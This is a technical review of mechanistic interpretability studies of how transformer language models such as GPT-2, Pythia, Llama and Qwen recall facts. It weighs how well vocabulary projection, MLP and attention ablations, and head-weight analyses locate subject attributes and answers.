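The attributes could come from the token embeddings, from attention or from the MLPs. The embeddings score too low to be the main source. To compare the other two, Geva and colleagues zeroed either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the last-subject position for ten consecutive layers, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Zeroing the MLP outputs in early layers lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

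In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 17 models, cancelling five layers at a time. They also changed the measure to count a token if a separate language model judged it close in meaning to any word in the subject's set. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT models and most of the Llama models. In Llama 3.2 3B and most models based on Alibaba's Qwen, cancelling early attention layers also caused a large drop.

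Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models keep facts mainly in attention, but another of their experiments points to the MLP layers. They used Meng and colleagues' method of adding noise and restoring a clean state, but kept one component's output at its noisy value. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, doing this to the most influential MLP layers removed 84% of the restoration's benefit, compared with 8% for attention. They suggest that attention has alternative paths around a blocked layer. That may be right, but it is safer to conclude that both components contribute in Qwen.

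The 88% figure doesn't show that early MLP outputs look like lists of attributes. An early MLP could write information that the unembedding matrix doesn't map to recognisable tokens until later layers transform it. Setting the early MLP's output to zero would still remove those tokens from layer 40. Setting ten outputs to zero might also disrupt the later layers more generally.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, projected the MLP outputs themselves in five models. They also subtracted the scores of another subject's attributes from those of the subject's own, a control that the attributes rate lacks. At the best layer, excluding the last, the difference was positive in every model but small, between 0.04 and 0.40 logits. If the output went straight to the unembedding matrix, even a difference of 0.40 would make the subject's own attributes only about 1.5 times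 as likely as the other subject's.

In the newer models, this difference also peaked late. Excluding the last layer, the difference in Llama 3.1 8B was largest at the second-to-last layer, whose output only one attention layer can read. The last layer had a much larger difference, up to 1.37 logits, but no attention layer follows it, so its output at the subject cannot reach the final position.

But cancelling the early MLP outputs at the subject lowered the right answer's logit by 3.1 to 5.5 across the five models, which divides its unnormalised probability by about 22 to 235. Kukreja and colleagues point out that this removes the layers' entire output, including content unrelated to attributes. Even so, the answer depends heavily on outputs from layers where the readable signal is weak.

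### A measure that relies on the method it tests

The attributes rate is computed from a vocabulary projection, so it can't measure how much information the projection misses. A vector that encoded every fact about Beats Music in directions the unembedding matrix maps to zero would score close to zero.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projection only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers, so the rate could rise because information that was already there becomes easier to read. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

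The reply is reasonable for the embeddings. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so projection should work fairly well on its embeddings, and a low score there probably means that the attributes are missing. But the reply doesn't settle what happens in the middle layers, where MLPs may add the attributes well before they become readable. The last few layers are also an awkward place to look for stored facts, because the vector at "Music" is used to predict the next word, and words on the same topic may rise in the list for that reason.

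One can avoid the circularity by changing the subject's vector and measuring the final answer, without projecting the vector. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, did this with facts that change over time. The correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but if the year is 2020, it is "Juventus". They ran a model on both prompts and copied the vector at the subject's last token from one run into the other.

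In all four models tested, the copied vector raised the logit of the answer for its own year, lowered the logit of the answer for the other run's year, and hardly changed the logits of answers for the remaining years. The right answer's logit rose by 59% to 77% of the difference between the two runs for political offices, and by 29% to 50% for sports teams. An average shift for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The subject's vector therefore contains specific information about who held which post when, whether or not a token list shows it.

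### Why a direct reading can miss what matters

The linear function that a head applies to each vector it reads is a fixed matrix, W_OV. It is the product of two smaller matrices, one that compresses the vector and one that expands the result to full length. If α_p is the head's attention weight on position p and x_p is the vector there, the head adds

Σ α_p W_OV x_p

to the final position. Because this is linear in x_p, each part of the subject's vector makes its own contribution. Suppose a neuron writes the sub-update mv at "Music". Leaving out layer normalisation and everything the other layers do, the head adds α m W_OV v at "by", and the logit of the attribute a changes by

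α m (u_a · W_OV v)

where u_a is the attribute's row of the unembedding matrix. A direct projection of the value vector computes u_a · v instead, and the two numbers can be completely different.

For example, in a model with two dimensions, "Apple" could have the unembedding vector u_a = (1, 0) and "headphones" (0, 1). The head's matrix, W_OV = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], moves the second number of a vector into first place and discards the first number. The table compares two value vectors, with the coefficient and the attention weight both set to 1.

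| Value vector | "Apple", read directly | "headphones", read directly | "Apple", after the head | "headphones", after the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vector v = (0, 1) has a direct score of 0 for "Apple", but W_OV v = (1, 0), so its score after the head is 1. Someone reading v's token list would call it a headphones neuron and have no reason to connect it with the answer. The other vector has "Apple" at the top of its list but contributes nothing through this head. So a direct reading can miss neurons that contribute to the answer and select others that don't.

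How often this happens in a real model depends on its heads. If a head copies its input, so that W_OV v points in roughly the same direction as v, the direct list is a good guide. But no head can copy everything, because each one compresses its input. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, a head reduces vectors of 1,600 numbers to 64, so it discards most of the directions in which a neuron could write.

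The formula also covers only one path. Other layers at "Music" process the neuron's output before the head reads it, and later layers process what the head writes. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which accounts for these paths by averaging, over many prompts, a vector's effect on the final-layer vectors at its own and later positions.

One fix is to multiply each value vector by a head's W_OV before projecting it, but this requires choosing the head. This GPT-2 has 307,200 value vectors and 1,200 heads, and pairing every value vector with every head in a later layer gives about 180 million lists. Only a few of these lists matter for a given prompt, and finding them requires running the model.

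### Where the answer ranks in the subject's list

Geva and colleagues conclude that attention does more than copy a token already at the top of the subject's list. If it only copied the answer, "Apple" should already be near the top of the list at "Music". They examined extraction events in attention, which occurred in at least one layer for about two-thirds of GPT-2's prompts, and found that the answer had an average rank of 999.5 in the subject's own vector.

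An average rank is hard to interpret because a few extreme cases can dominate it. If the answer ranked tenth in 95% of cases and 20,000th in the other 5%, the average would also be about 1,000. Geva and colleagues don't report a median, so the answer might rank fairly near the top in most cases.

A rank of 1,000 is also better than it sounds, because a random token would have an average rank of about 25,000. When the relation comes after the subject in the prompt, the subject's vector can't depend on which attribute is requested, so other words the model associates with the subject may rank above that attribute. Even if a vector ranked all 1,154 words from a subject's Wikipedia set above the rest of the vocabulary, in random order, each word would have an average rank of nearly 580.

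The top-token list at the subject therefore shows reasonably well what the subject is about, but it predicts the model's answer poorly. The layer at which the list becomes useful also varies. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the examples printed from layer 25 of GPT-2 include "Jr", "era" and "Architects", but nothing about hockey. By layer 35 they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

Geva and colleagues also tested whether attention can extract attributes without the enriched vector. In the later attention layers, they replaced the subject's vectors with those from an earlier layer, before most of the enrichment. This reduced the share of prompts with an extraction event by up to half. Doing the same at the other positions had a weaker effect, except when the vectors came straight from the embeddings. Extraction therefore depends on what the layers add at the subject, though in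 many cases an early version of the vector was enough.

### Subject, relation and mixed heads

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that attention in Pythia 2.8B is less selective than in the three-step account, which suggests that attention finds and writes only the correct attribute. They used 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. They split each head's output by the position it came from and projected each part onto the vocabulary. Projection is natural here because the output is already at the final position.

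They call a head a subject head if the part of its output that comes from the subject's tokens adds, on average, more than ten times as much to the right answer's logit as the part that comes from the relation's tokens. For a relation head the ratio is reversed, and mixed heads fall in between. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads write attributes of the subject, often regardless of the question. A head that extracts "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the prompt is about which country he is from. Relation heads write many possible answers to the question, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. On the Colosseum prompt, a subject head might raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head those of "Italy", "Spain" and "France". Only "Italy" gains from both, so it can get the highest combined score even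 if neither head ranks it first.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer whose heads divide the work similarly. One head writes the sum of all attributes of the requested type. Another writes the negative sum of all attributes that don't belong to the subject, so the right answer is the only attribute that the first head promotes and the second doesn't suppress.

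Across the dataset, excluding several components that suppress the answer, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs at the final position 30%. These percentages don't measure how much of the knowledge each component supplies, because a head that adds 5 to the logit of every country contributes a lot to "Italy" without helping the model choose Italy over Spain.

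Such a head can still be essential, because the answer also has to score higher than every word that isn't a country. For the country prompts, cutting the direct path from the relation heads to the output lowered the typical probability of the right answer from about 60% to under 2%, while cutting the direct path from the subject heads lowered it to 17%. On sports questions, removing the subject heads' contribution lowered it only from 51% to 45%.

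Chughtai and colleagues also applied the correction suggested by the W_OV formula, multiplying the vector at the subject's last token by a subject head's W_OV before projecting it onto the vocabulary. For Michael Jordan, the same vector gives very different token lists depending on which head's W_OV is used.

| Subject head for | Michael Jordan | Stephen Hawking | The Colosseum |
|---|---|---|---|
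| Sports (layer 22, head 17) | basketball, NBA | nothing clear | nothing clear |
| Countries (layer 17, head 2) | USA, America, Chicago | England, Britain, London | Italy, Rome, Roman |
| Universities (layer 18, head 14) | Chicago, Illinois | Cambridge, mathematic | nothing clear |

These lists come much closer to answering a question than the direct list does, since each head selects one kind of attribute. They also show that a head's label is only approximate. Another sports head gives "fight" for the Colosseum, and for the physicist Niels Bohr it gives "energies", "ATP" and "energy". ATP is both the men's tennis association and the molecule that carries energy in cells. The table is a qualitative check on a few chosen heads and subjects, so it doesn't show how often reading a head this way would give the right answer.

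The division between head types was less clear in the larger Pythia 6.9B. One head that read only from the relation's tokens still wrote "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer promoted the right sport. Information about the subject had moved to the word "sport" before the head read it, and knockout at the final position does not block that step.

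### Facts in the attention weights

Attention heads may store some attributes themselves, as well as extract those stored by the MLPs. Geva and colleagues looked for subject-attribute pairs in the heads' weights. Without running the model, they applied each head's W_OV to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and projected the results onto the vocabulary. They counted a match if the attribute was among the top ten tokens for any token of the subject. At least one head had a match for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network.

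Some of the examples look like knowledge about the subject, such as a head in layer 37 that maps "iPod" to "Apple" for the iPod Classic. Others look more like guesses from a name. For the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch, the match is between "van" and "Amsterdam". Another head maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". Such a mapping would give the same answer for anyone with a similar name, a problem that *Fact Finding* tried to avoid.

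The percentages also lack a baseline. Many CounterFact answers are common cities, countries and languages, and a head that specialises in places would have some of them in its top ten for many different tokens. Counting matches for mismatched subjects would show how much of the 30% to expect by chance.

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) tested more systematically whether such mappings describe what heads do. For each relation, they calculated the share of pairs, such as England and London, that a head's weights encode. They then ran the model on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked how often the head's output promoted the same target.

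In Llama 3.1 8B, the two measures correlated at 0.85 across heads for countries and their capitals, but only at 0.46 to 0.49 for products and their companies, the relation closest to Beats Music and Apple. The data excludes names like Beats Music because both members of a pair have to be single tokens. A head's weights therefore seem to be a good guide for simple, regular relations but a much weaker one for facts that a model has to learn case by case.

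In one model, removing the attention heads with the highest scores for capitals reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero without reducing accuracy on other tasks. Removing random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. But a head is a single linear map, so it can turn "France" into "Paris" only if the vector for "France" already differs from the vector for "Spain" in a way the map can use. The fact is therefore partly in the head and partly in the vector it reads. This may explain why both sides of the debate over where facts are stored can point to successful interventions.

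### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2023, but the main result also holds in later ones. Niwa and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two other models of similar size. They looked for heads where replacing the relation changed attention to the last-subject position more than replacing the year did. They selected the top 10% without looking at the answers, and removed only what these heads carried from the last-subject position to the final position.

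This changed between 52% and 67% of the previously correct predictions, depending on the model. Removing the same kind of contribution from random heads, matched for size, changed only between 8% and 12%. The experiment identifies the heads without token lists, so it supports the third step of the route without the circularity of the attributes rate. It also complicates the route, because the year also reaches the final position directly, and MLPs there turn it into a preference for one answer.

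In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) examined the second step, in which the relation reaches the final position, in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream just before the model wrote the answer, and trained a linear classifier on these recordings to identify which of five relations the text expressed. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

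The classifier was right 90% to 91% of the time when it used each head's whole output, but only about 65% of the time when it used just the part that came from the subject's last token. Most of the information about the relation must therefore come from other tokens, as the three-step account predicts. The 65% could mean that the relation affects what the heads read from the subject, or that the classifier can guess the relation from the subject alone, since a text about a bridge is likely to say what the bridge crosses.

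The classifier's success also varied widely between relations. In a harder test with 16 relations on Llama 3.1 8B, its combined score for precision and recall was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to and 40% for "part of". Popovič and Färber stress that their analysis explains the classifier's decisions, not the model's, and that the model may use the same head outputs differently or not at all.

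## How often an MLP update at the final position names the answer

Vocabulary projection should work best at the final position, where an MLP's output can raise the score of "Apple" directly.

In 2023, Geva and colleagues measured how often extraction events occur in MLP and attention updates at the final position. An extraction event occurs when the top token of one layer's update is the token that the model goes on to predict.

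| | GPT-2, MLP | GPT-2, attention | GPT-J, MLP | GPT-J, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an event in at least one layer | 31.3% | 68.2% | 41% | 76.7% |
| Average number of layers with an event | 0.38 | 2.15 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Share of all updates that are events | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.8% |

The last row divides the average number of layers with an event by the number of layers, 48 in GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J. Projecting one randomly chosen MLP update from GPT-2's final position puts the answer at the top less than 1% of the time, even though the model gets the question right. The 31.3% is higher because each prompt gives 48 chances, but it is still far above the roughly 0.1% that random vectors would give.

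### Did the MLP or attention get there first?

An MLP update that names "Apple" may only repeat what attention has already written. Geva and colleagues report that "for 17.4% of these examples" an attention event came before the MLP event, and that for another 10.2% there was no attention event. "These examples" could mean all the prompts or only those with an MLP event. The table shows the GPT-2 figures under both readings, as shares of all prompts.

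| | 17.4% and 10.2% of all prompts | 17.4% and 10.2% of prompts with an MLP event |
|---|---|---|
| MLP event, attention event earlier | 17.4% | 5.4% |
| MLP event, no attention event | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| MLP event, attention event only later | 3.7% | 22.7% |
| Attention event only | 47.1% | 40.1% |
| No event of either type | 21.6% | 28.6% |

MLPs are the first to name the answer in about 14% or 26% of prompts, depending on how the finding is read. The wording slightly favours 26%. But *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) interprets the finding as showing that MLPs often just forward an answer that attention has extracted, which fits 14% better.

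Under either reading, the bottom row shows that in more than a fifth of the prompts, GPT-2 gives the correct answer even though it is not the top token of any MLP or attention update in any layer. In these cases, the answer must become the top token only when the updates are added together.

### What a match at the top can miss

As a measure of how much MLPs contribute, the extraction rate can be too low or too high.

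Suppose ten MLP layers each raise the logit of "Apple" by 1 and the logits of four other tokens by 1.5, with a different four in each layer. "Apple" is fifth in all ten lists, so there are no extraction events. But its logit has risen by 10 in total, which multiplies its unnormalised probability by about 22,000, while no other token's logit has risen by more than 1.5. An MLP can also help "Apple" by lowering the logit of a competing token such as "Google", and the top of the list doesn't show that either.

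Suppose attention has already raised the logit of "Apple" by 8, and a later MLP raises it by 0.3 and every other token's by less. This counts as an extraction event, even though the MLP multiplies the unnormalised probability of "Apple" by only 1.35.

To avoid counting repeats in Llama 3.2 3B, Lu and colleagues counted only the first layer in which an update named the answer. They found that attention in layer 15 was especially important for English prompts. However, they analyzed attention and MLPs separately, so their method excludes repeats by later MLPs but could still count the first MLP that copies an earlier attention output.

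### Promoting a class and selecting a member

Like a relation head, an MLP could raise the scores of all possible answers without favouring the right one.

Let s(w) be the score that an update gives to token w, a the right answer, and s̄ the average score over all answers of the right type. Then

s(a) = s̄ + (s(a) − s̄)

The first term promotes the whole class over other words. The second selects one member of the class over the others, and only this term requires information about the subject.

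For example, suppose a vocabulary has 100 cities and 10,000 other words, all equally likely, and the prompt is "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" An attention head adds 5 to the logit of "Paris". This raises the probability of "Paris" to only 1.4%, because there are so many other words. If an MLP also adds 8 to the logit of every city, the probability rises to 59%. Although the MLP supplied 8 of the 13 added to the logit of "Paris", it would have added the same amount to every city if the question had been about the Colosseum.

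This seems close to what Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B, where they attributed 30% of the right answer's logit to MLPs at the final position. To see how much the answer depends on this contribution, they cut the MLPs' direct path to the output and measured the change in loss. The table converts their results for eight relations into the typical probability of the right answer. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of cutting the direct path from subject heads, which read attributes from the subject's tokens.

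| Relation | Intact model | Without MLPs' direct effect | Without subject heads' direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport a person plays | 51% | 1.9% | 45% |
| Country a landmark is in | 60% | 21% | 17% |
| Capital city | 24% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| League a person plays in | 21% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| University of a professor | 54% | 0.6% | 24% |
| Main macronutrient of a food | 20% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Company that makes a product | 47% | 7.3% | 20% |
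| Country a person is from | 31% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

In five of the eight relations, cutting the MLPs' direct path to the output does more damage than cutting the subject heads' direct path. Some of this damage may not be specific to the question, since the cut removes everything the MLPs write directly to the output, including unrelated content.

But the MLPs' output hardly depends on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues projected the summed outputs of all the MLP layers onto the vocabulary. The sum raised the scores of many possible answers, and it raised the correct answer's score less than those of others. The scores of individual sports, countries and capitals varied little from one subject to another.

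For "England has the capital city of", the top tokens in the summed MLP output include "Budapest", "Oslo", "Birmingham", "Belfast" and "Cincinnati", but "London" isn't among the first 50. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the list begins with "Niger", "Burk" (presumably for Burkina Faso) and "Georgia", and "France" isn't in the first 50 either. A reader could tell from these lists what type of answer the prompt calls for, but not the answer itself. Even the type doesn't match exactly, since Birmingham and Cincinnati are not capitals.

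Chughtai and colleagues may understate how much the MLPs favour the right answer. In similar charts for attention heads, they compare the right attribute with the average of the five other attributes with the largest contributions. If they did the same for MLPs, the right attribute would tend to score below that average even if the MLPs didn't favour any attribute in the class over the rest. The token lists don't have this problem. Adding up all the layers could also hide an MLP that favours the right answer if other layers cancel its contribution.

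The researchers also swapped the final-position MLP outputs between prompts about different athletes, and on average this had no significant effect on the predicted sport. For some other relations, the effect of the MLP outputs did depend on the subject, and the researchers don't explain why. Their evidence therefore supports the view that promoting a class is one function of these MLPs, and probably the main one for several relations, but it doesn't rule out selection.

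Class promotion might also explain some of the extraction events in GPT-2. If an MLP promotes a dozen languages whenever the prompt asks for someone's native language, the right one will sometimes be at the top by chance, especially if it is a common answer such as French. This may happen often. When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject, attention updates still named the answer in 30.2% of prompts. Information about the subject may have leaked through the words in between, but some of these answers were probably guesses based on the relation alone. Counting how often an MLP's top token is the right answer to a different prompt with the same relation would show how many MLP events are such guesses.

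### GPT-2's last MLP

Only the final layer normalisation comes between the last layer's MLP and the output. If projection fails at this layer, the failure can't be due to later layers changing the result.

*Darkness Visible* tests whether the last MLP of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) can produce factual answers by itself, using 160 prompts in 15 categories, from capitals to physics. For each prompt, it adds up the contributions of about 3,040 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, starting with the largest, and checks whether the right token reaches the top ten of the projected sum. It leaves out 27 neurons that the paper treats separately because they seem to regulate the layer's output rather than add content.

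With raw value vectors, the right token never reached the top ten. This result is less informative than it may seem, because without the coefficients the prompt affects only the order in which the neurons are added, and the full sum is the same for every question. The top ten tokens for a single fixed vector could not include the answers to 160 different questions.

The fairer version multiplies each value vector by its coefficient on the prompt. It put the right token in the top ten for 18 of the 160 prompts, or 11%. The median rank was 1,905 (the paper's table gives 1,858), which is within the top 4% of the vocabulary. So the MLP usually ranks the right token above most others, but too low for someone reading a list of the top tokens to find it.

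| Prompt, abbreviated | Answer | Rank in the full model | Rank in the weighted MLP sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 km per | second | 1 | 1 |
| 100 degrees | C | 3 | 1 |
| created by Linus | Tor | 1 | 1 |
| blue | whale | 1 | 26,557 |
| France is | Paris | 5 | 6,092 |
| language of Germany | German | 4 | 45,848 |

The successes are mostly phrases with very few plausible continuations. "300,000 km per" has so few likely answers that promoting all of them is almost the same as selecting the right one. None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten, and their median rank was 14,960. They would rank higher if the MLP strongly promoted cities in general, so the last layer seems neither to promote cities nor to select the right one. In Pythia, the summed output clearly promoted cities, but the sum covered all the layers, so earlier ones may have been responsible.

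"Whale" is the clearest case of an answer that comes from outside the last MLP. The full model ranks it first, but the last MLP's neurons together rank it in the bottom half of the vocabulary.

The 11% isn't directly comparable with the 31.3% from the larger GPT-2. It covers one layer instead of 48, accepts an answer anywhere in the top ten instead of only in first place, and includes prompts that the model gets wrong. GPT-2 Small ranks the answer first in only three of the paper's ten examples, so the MLP is unlikely to be the only reason the answer is missing. Adding neurons in order of size is sensible because it doesn't use the answer, but thousands of larger contributions could mask a small group of neurons that does favour "Paris".

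The last layer may also be an unusual place to look for facts. *Darkness Visible* argues that attention has usually put together a good set of candidates by then, and that the last MLP mainly corrects the prediction where needed. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the last MLP's effect depended on how predictable the text was, which the paper measures by counting how many of seven particular neurons are active. The MLP raised the probability of the actual next token by an average of 18.7 percentage points where none were active, and lowered it by 2 points where all seven were. The paper predicts that MLPs in the middle layers do more to promote the right answer. A failure in this layer of one small model is therefore weak evidence about the other layers or about larger models.

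### When MLPs choose between rivals

The best evidence that MLPs at the final position can select one member of a category comes from facts that change over time, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, which changed from Real Madrid to Juventus. An MLP that promotes all football clubs equally can't change which of these two clubs the model prefers.

As in their experiment on the subject's vector, Niwa and colleagues compared two runs that differ only in the year, but this time they intervened at the final position. They replaced the part of one run's attention output that came from the year's tokens with the same part from the other run. In the Ronaldo example, the final position of the 2010 prompt receives the signal for 2020, while the subject's vector still comes from the 2010 prompt. They then measured the logit of "Juventus" minus that of "Real Madrid".

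The new signal closed 37% to 49% of the gap between the two runs, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment but held every MLP output at the final position fixed, the signal closed at most 1%. The information about the year that attention supplies therefore has almost no effect on the answer by itself, and the MLPs turn it into a preference for one club over another. The MLPs accounted for 43% to 68% of the gap for sports teams and 16% to 23% for political offices.

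In this experiment, the MLPs could be changing the queries of later attention heads rather than writing the name of the club. So Niwa and colleagues also projected each MLP output onto the difference between the two answers' rows of the unembedding matrix. In all four models, the MLPs in a band of upper layers contributed more to the logit of the right answer for the year than to that of the other answer, while those in lower and middle layers contributed about equally to both. But this measurement uses the normal runs, in which the subject's vector also contains information about the year, so some of the difference could already have been present in what the MLPs received from attention.

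Together, the two results are good evidence that MLPs help select the answer to questions like these, but they don't show that those MLPs store the fact. Attention might bring several of Ronaldo's clubs to the final position along with some information about dates, so that the MLPs only have to match the year.

The second measurement also projects the MLP output onto the vocabulary, but it compares the scores of two tokens chosen in advance. If an MLP output ranks "Juventus" 400th and "Real" 900th, the difference between their scores shows a preference that a list of the top 50 tokens would not show. Researchers have to know both candidates beforehand, so the method can only confirm a suspected answer.

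MLPs also seem to help determine which answer a model gives when a question has several. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies how models list three answers to a question. It reports that attention at the last token promotes all three in the final layers, while MLPs lower the scores of answers the model has already given and raise those of new ones. Much of this selection within a class may depend on what is already in the text rather than on stored facts.

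In the same paper, when the researchers blocked the last token's attention to itself, late MLPs seemed to compensate by promoting the answers more. An MLP's contribution can therefore differ when part of the model is blocked, which makes it harder to work out how much each component contributes in normal use.

### Evidence from larger models

Pythia 2.8B and the two GPT models are old and fairly small, so the same breakdown for newer models would be useful. The closest one is in *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), which studies why models often recall facts less well about something in a picture than about something named in text. The paper examined text-only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on 100 correctly answered questions each.

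The researchers added noise to the subject's tokens and recorded how much each attention and MLP output changed. They then multiplied each change by the gradient of the resulting error to estimate its effect on the prediction. At the last token, both MLPs and attention were important in the middle-to-late layers of every model they tested.

This is some evidence against the view that final-position MLPs only promote a class. Because the noise was limited to the subject, an MLP that promoted the same countries for every landmark would have had nearly the same output with or without the noise, and would have scored close to zero. The MLPs that scored highly must have responded to information about the subject. However, they may only have amplified an answer that attention had already supplied, and noise in the subject could also have made the model less sure what type of answer to give. The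 scores also leave out the sign of the effect, so an MLP that worked against the right answer would look just as important as one that supported it.

Venhoff and colleagues also measured the effect through all routes, including later layers, so their scores can't be read as shares of the answer's logit, as the 30% in Pythia can. Nor can the results of *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which removed parts of a model and found that MLPs mattered more than attention for factual tokens. An MLP could have such an effect without writing the answer, by supplying information that attention later extracts.

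The two kinds of measurement can lead to opposite conclusions about whether attention or MLPs contribute more to the answer. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, attention updates at the final position name the answer in more than twice as many prompts as MLP updates do. But in the restoration experiment by Choe and colleagues, holding this model's most influential MLP layers at their noisy values removed 70% of the benefit, compared with 31% for attention.

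## Attributes that span several tokens or languages

Geva and colleagues let the first token stand for the whole answer, so an update whose top token is "Wash" counts as an extraction event for Washington. Many of the lists above also contain fragments like this, such as "Tor" for Torvalds, "Burk" for Burkina Faso and "Herm" for Hermione.

### Why a long name has no row

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, usually with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words become single tokens and rarer ones remain in pieces. Because the algorithm uses only frequency, the pieces often have no meaning of their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht et al., 2024) gives the example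 of "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same model splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

The unembedding matrix has one row per token, about 32,000 in Llama 2 and 128,000 in Llama 3. It has no row for "northeastern" or "San Francisco", so a projection can score only their pieces. The model runs once for each token it writes, so at the end of the prompt it needs to promote only the first piece of the answer, and the others may not appear in the projection.

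Suppose we ask a language model where a company has its headquarters, and the right answer is San Francisco. The table shows how likely the model is to write each full answer.

| Full answer | Probability | First token |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 40% | Los |
| San Diego | 35% | San |
| San Francisco | 25% | San |

The first token is "San" with a probability of 60%, so the model counts as knowing the answer under the first-token convention. But after "San" it would most likely write "Diego", and its most likely full answer is Los Angeles. An MLP update that raises the logit of "San" makes both San Diego and San Francisco more likely. Two neurons, one for each city, could both have "San" at the top of their lists, and a reader could tell them apart only if other tokens such as "Golden" or "Padres" also ranked highly.

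The opposite error occurs when the pieces are uninformative. If the answer is "northeastern" and its first token is "n", an update that promotes the answer perfectly has "n" at the top of its list, but many other words also start with that token. A person would probably dismiss the list as noise, while a program that compares the top token with the answer's first token would count it as a success. Fragments therefore tend to lower coherence scores and inflate the extraction rate.

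### What happens to the pieces of a name

Models seem to combine the tokens of a word or name internally. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict a nearby token, such as the current or preceding one, from the residual stream at a single position. For most tokens, the probes stay accurate many layers into the network. But at the last token of a CounterFact subject, accuracy on the current and preceding tokens drops sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", the probes soon fail to recover "Star" or even "Wars" from the vector at "Wars". The same drop occurs at the last token of ordinary multi-token words, but not at earlier tokens of a subject.

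The researchers call this token erasure and use it to search for the units a model treats as words. They score a sequence by how much the probes' confidence in its tokens falls between layers 1 and 9, with a penalty if confidence in tokens outside the sequence falls too. Erasure is clear on average, but searching for it is a poor way to list a model's vocabulary. From 500 Wikipedia articles, the search recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3. About 45% of the Llama 2 sequences were multi-token words or named entities, compared with 5% for Llama 3, and the search found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. One of the ten highest-scoring sequences from another text collection was a row of 72 equals signs.

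"Erasure" may also be too strong a word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to insert the vector at the last token of a multi-token word in Llama 2 7B into a word-repetition prompt. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. The vector must therefore still identify the word, even though linear probes trained on ordinary text can no longer recover its individual tokens.

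So a name's absence from a token list is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The model can encode which company the text is about even if the list at "Music" doesn't include "Beats" or "Music".

### MLP outputs that name the subject

Kaplan and colleagues also studied words that do have a row. They split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the vector at the last piece came to match the whole word. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The last line of the table covers words that have no row to match, so it uses the Patchscopes test instead.

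| Input | Best result in one layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split artificially | over 80%, layer 15 | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | about 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
| Words that normally take several tokens | 64%, layers 5 to 7 | 77.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than its token vocabulary, and that the MLPs retrieve words from it. When they read the MLP outputs for the misspelled words, the correct word was the closest match in at least one layer 70% of the time, usually a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream. (The paper's introduction gives 85%.)

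The researchers then removed the MLP outputs that matched the word, about 5% of layers, or one to two per word. Recovery of the word from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect. The test is partly circular, because they removed the outputs that pointed towards the word and then checked whether the stream still pointed towards it.

A test with capitals avoids the circularity because it measures the model's answer. The model gave the right capital for 95% of countries when the country's name was a single token and 88% when the researchers split it into two tokens. With the split names, removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 74%, and removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. An MLP output can therefore be readable and important for recalling "Paris" even though it reads as "France". An extraction rate or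 a search for attributes would miss its contribution.

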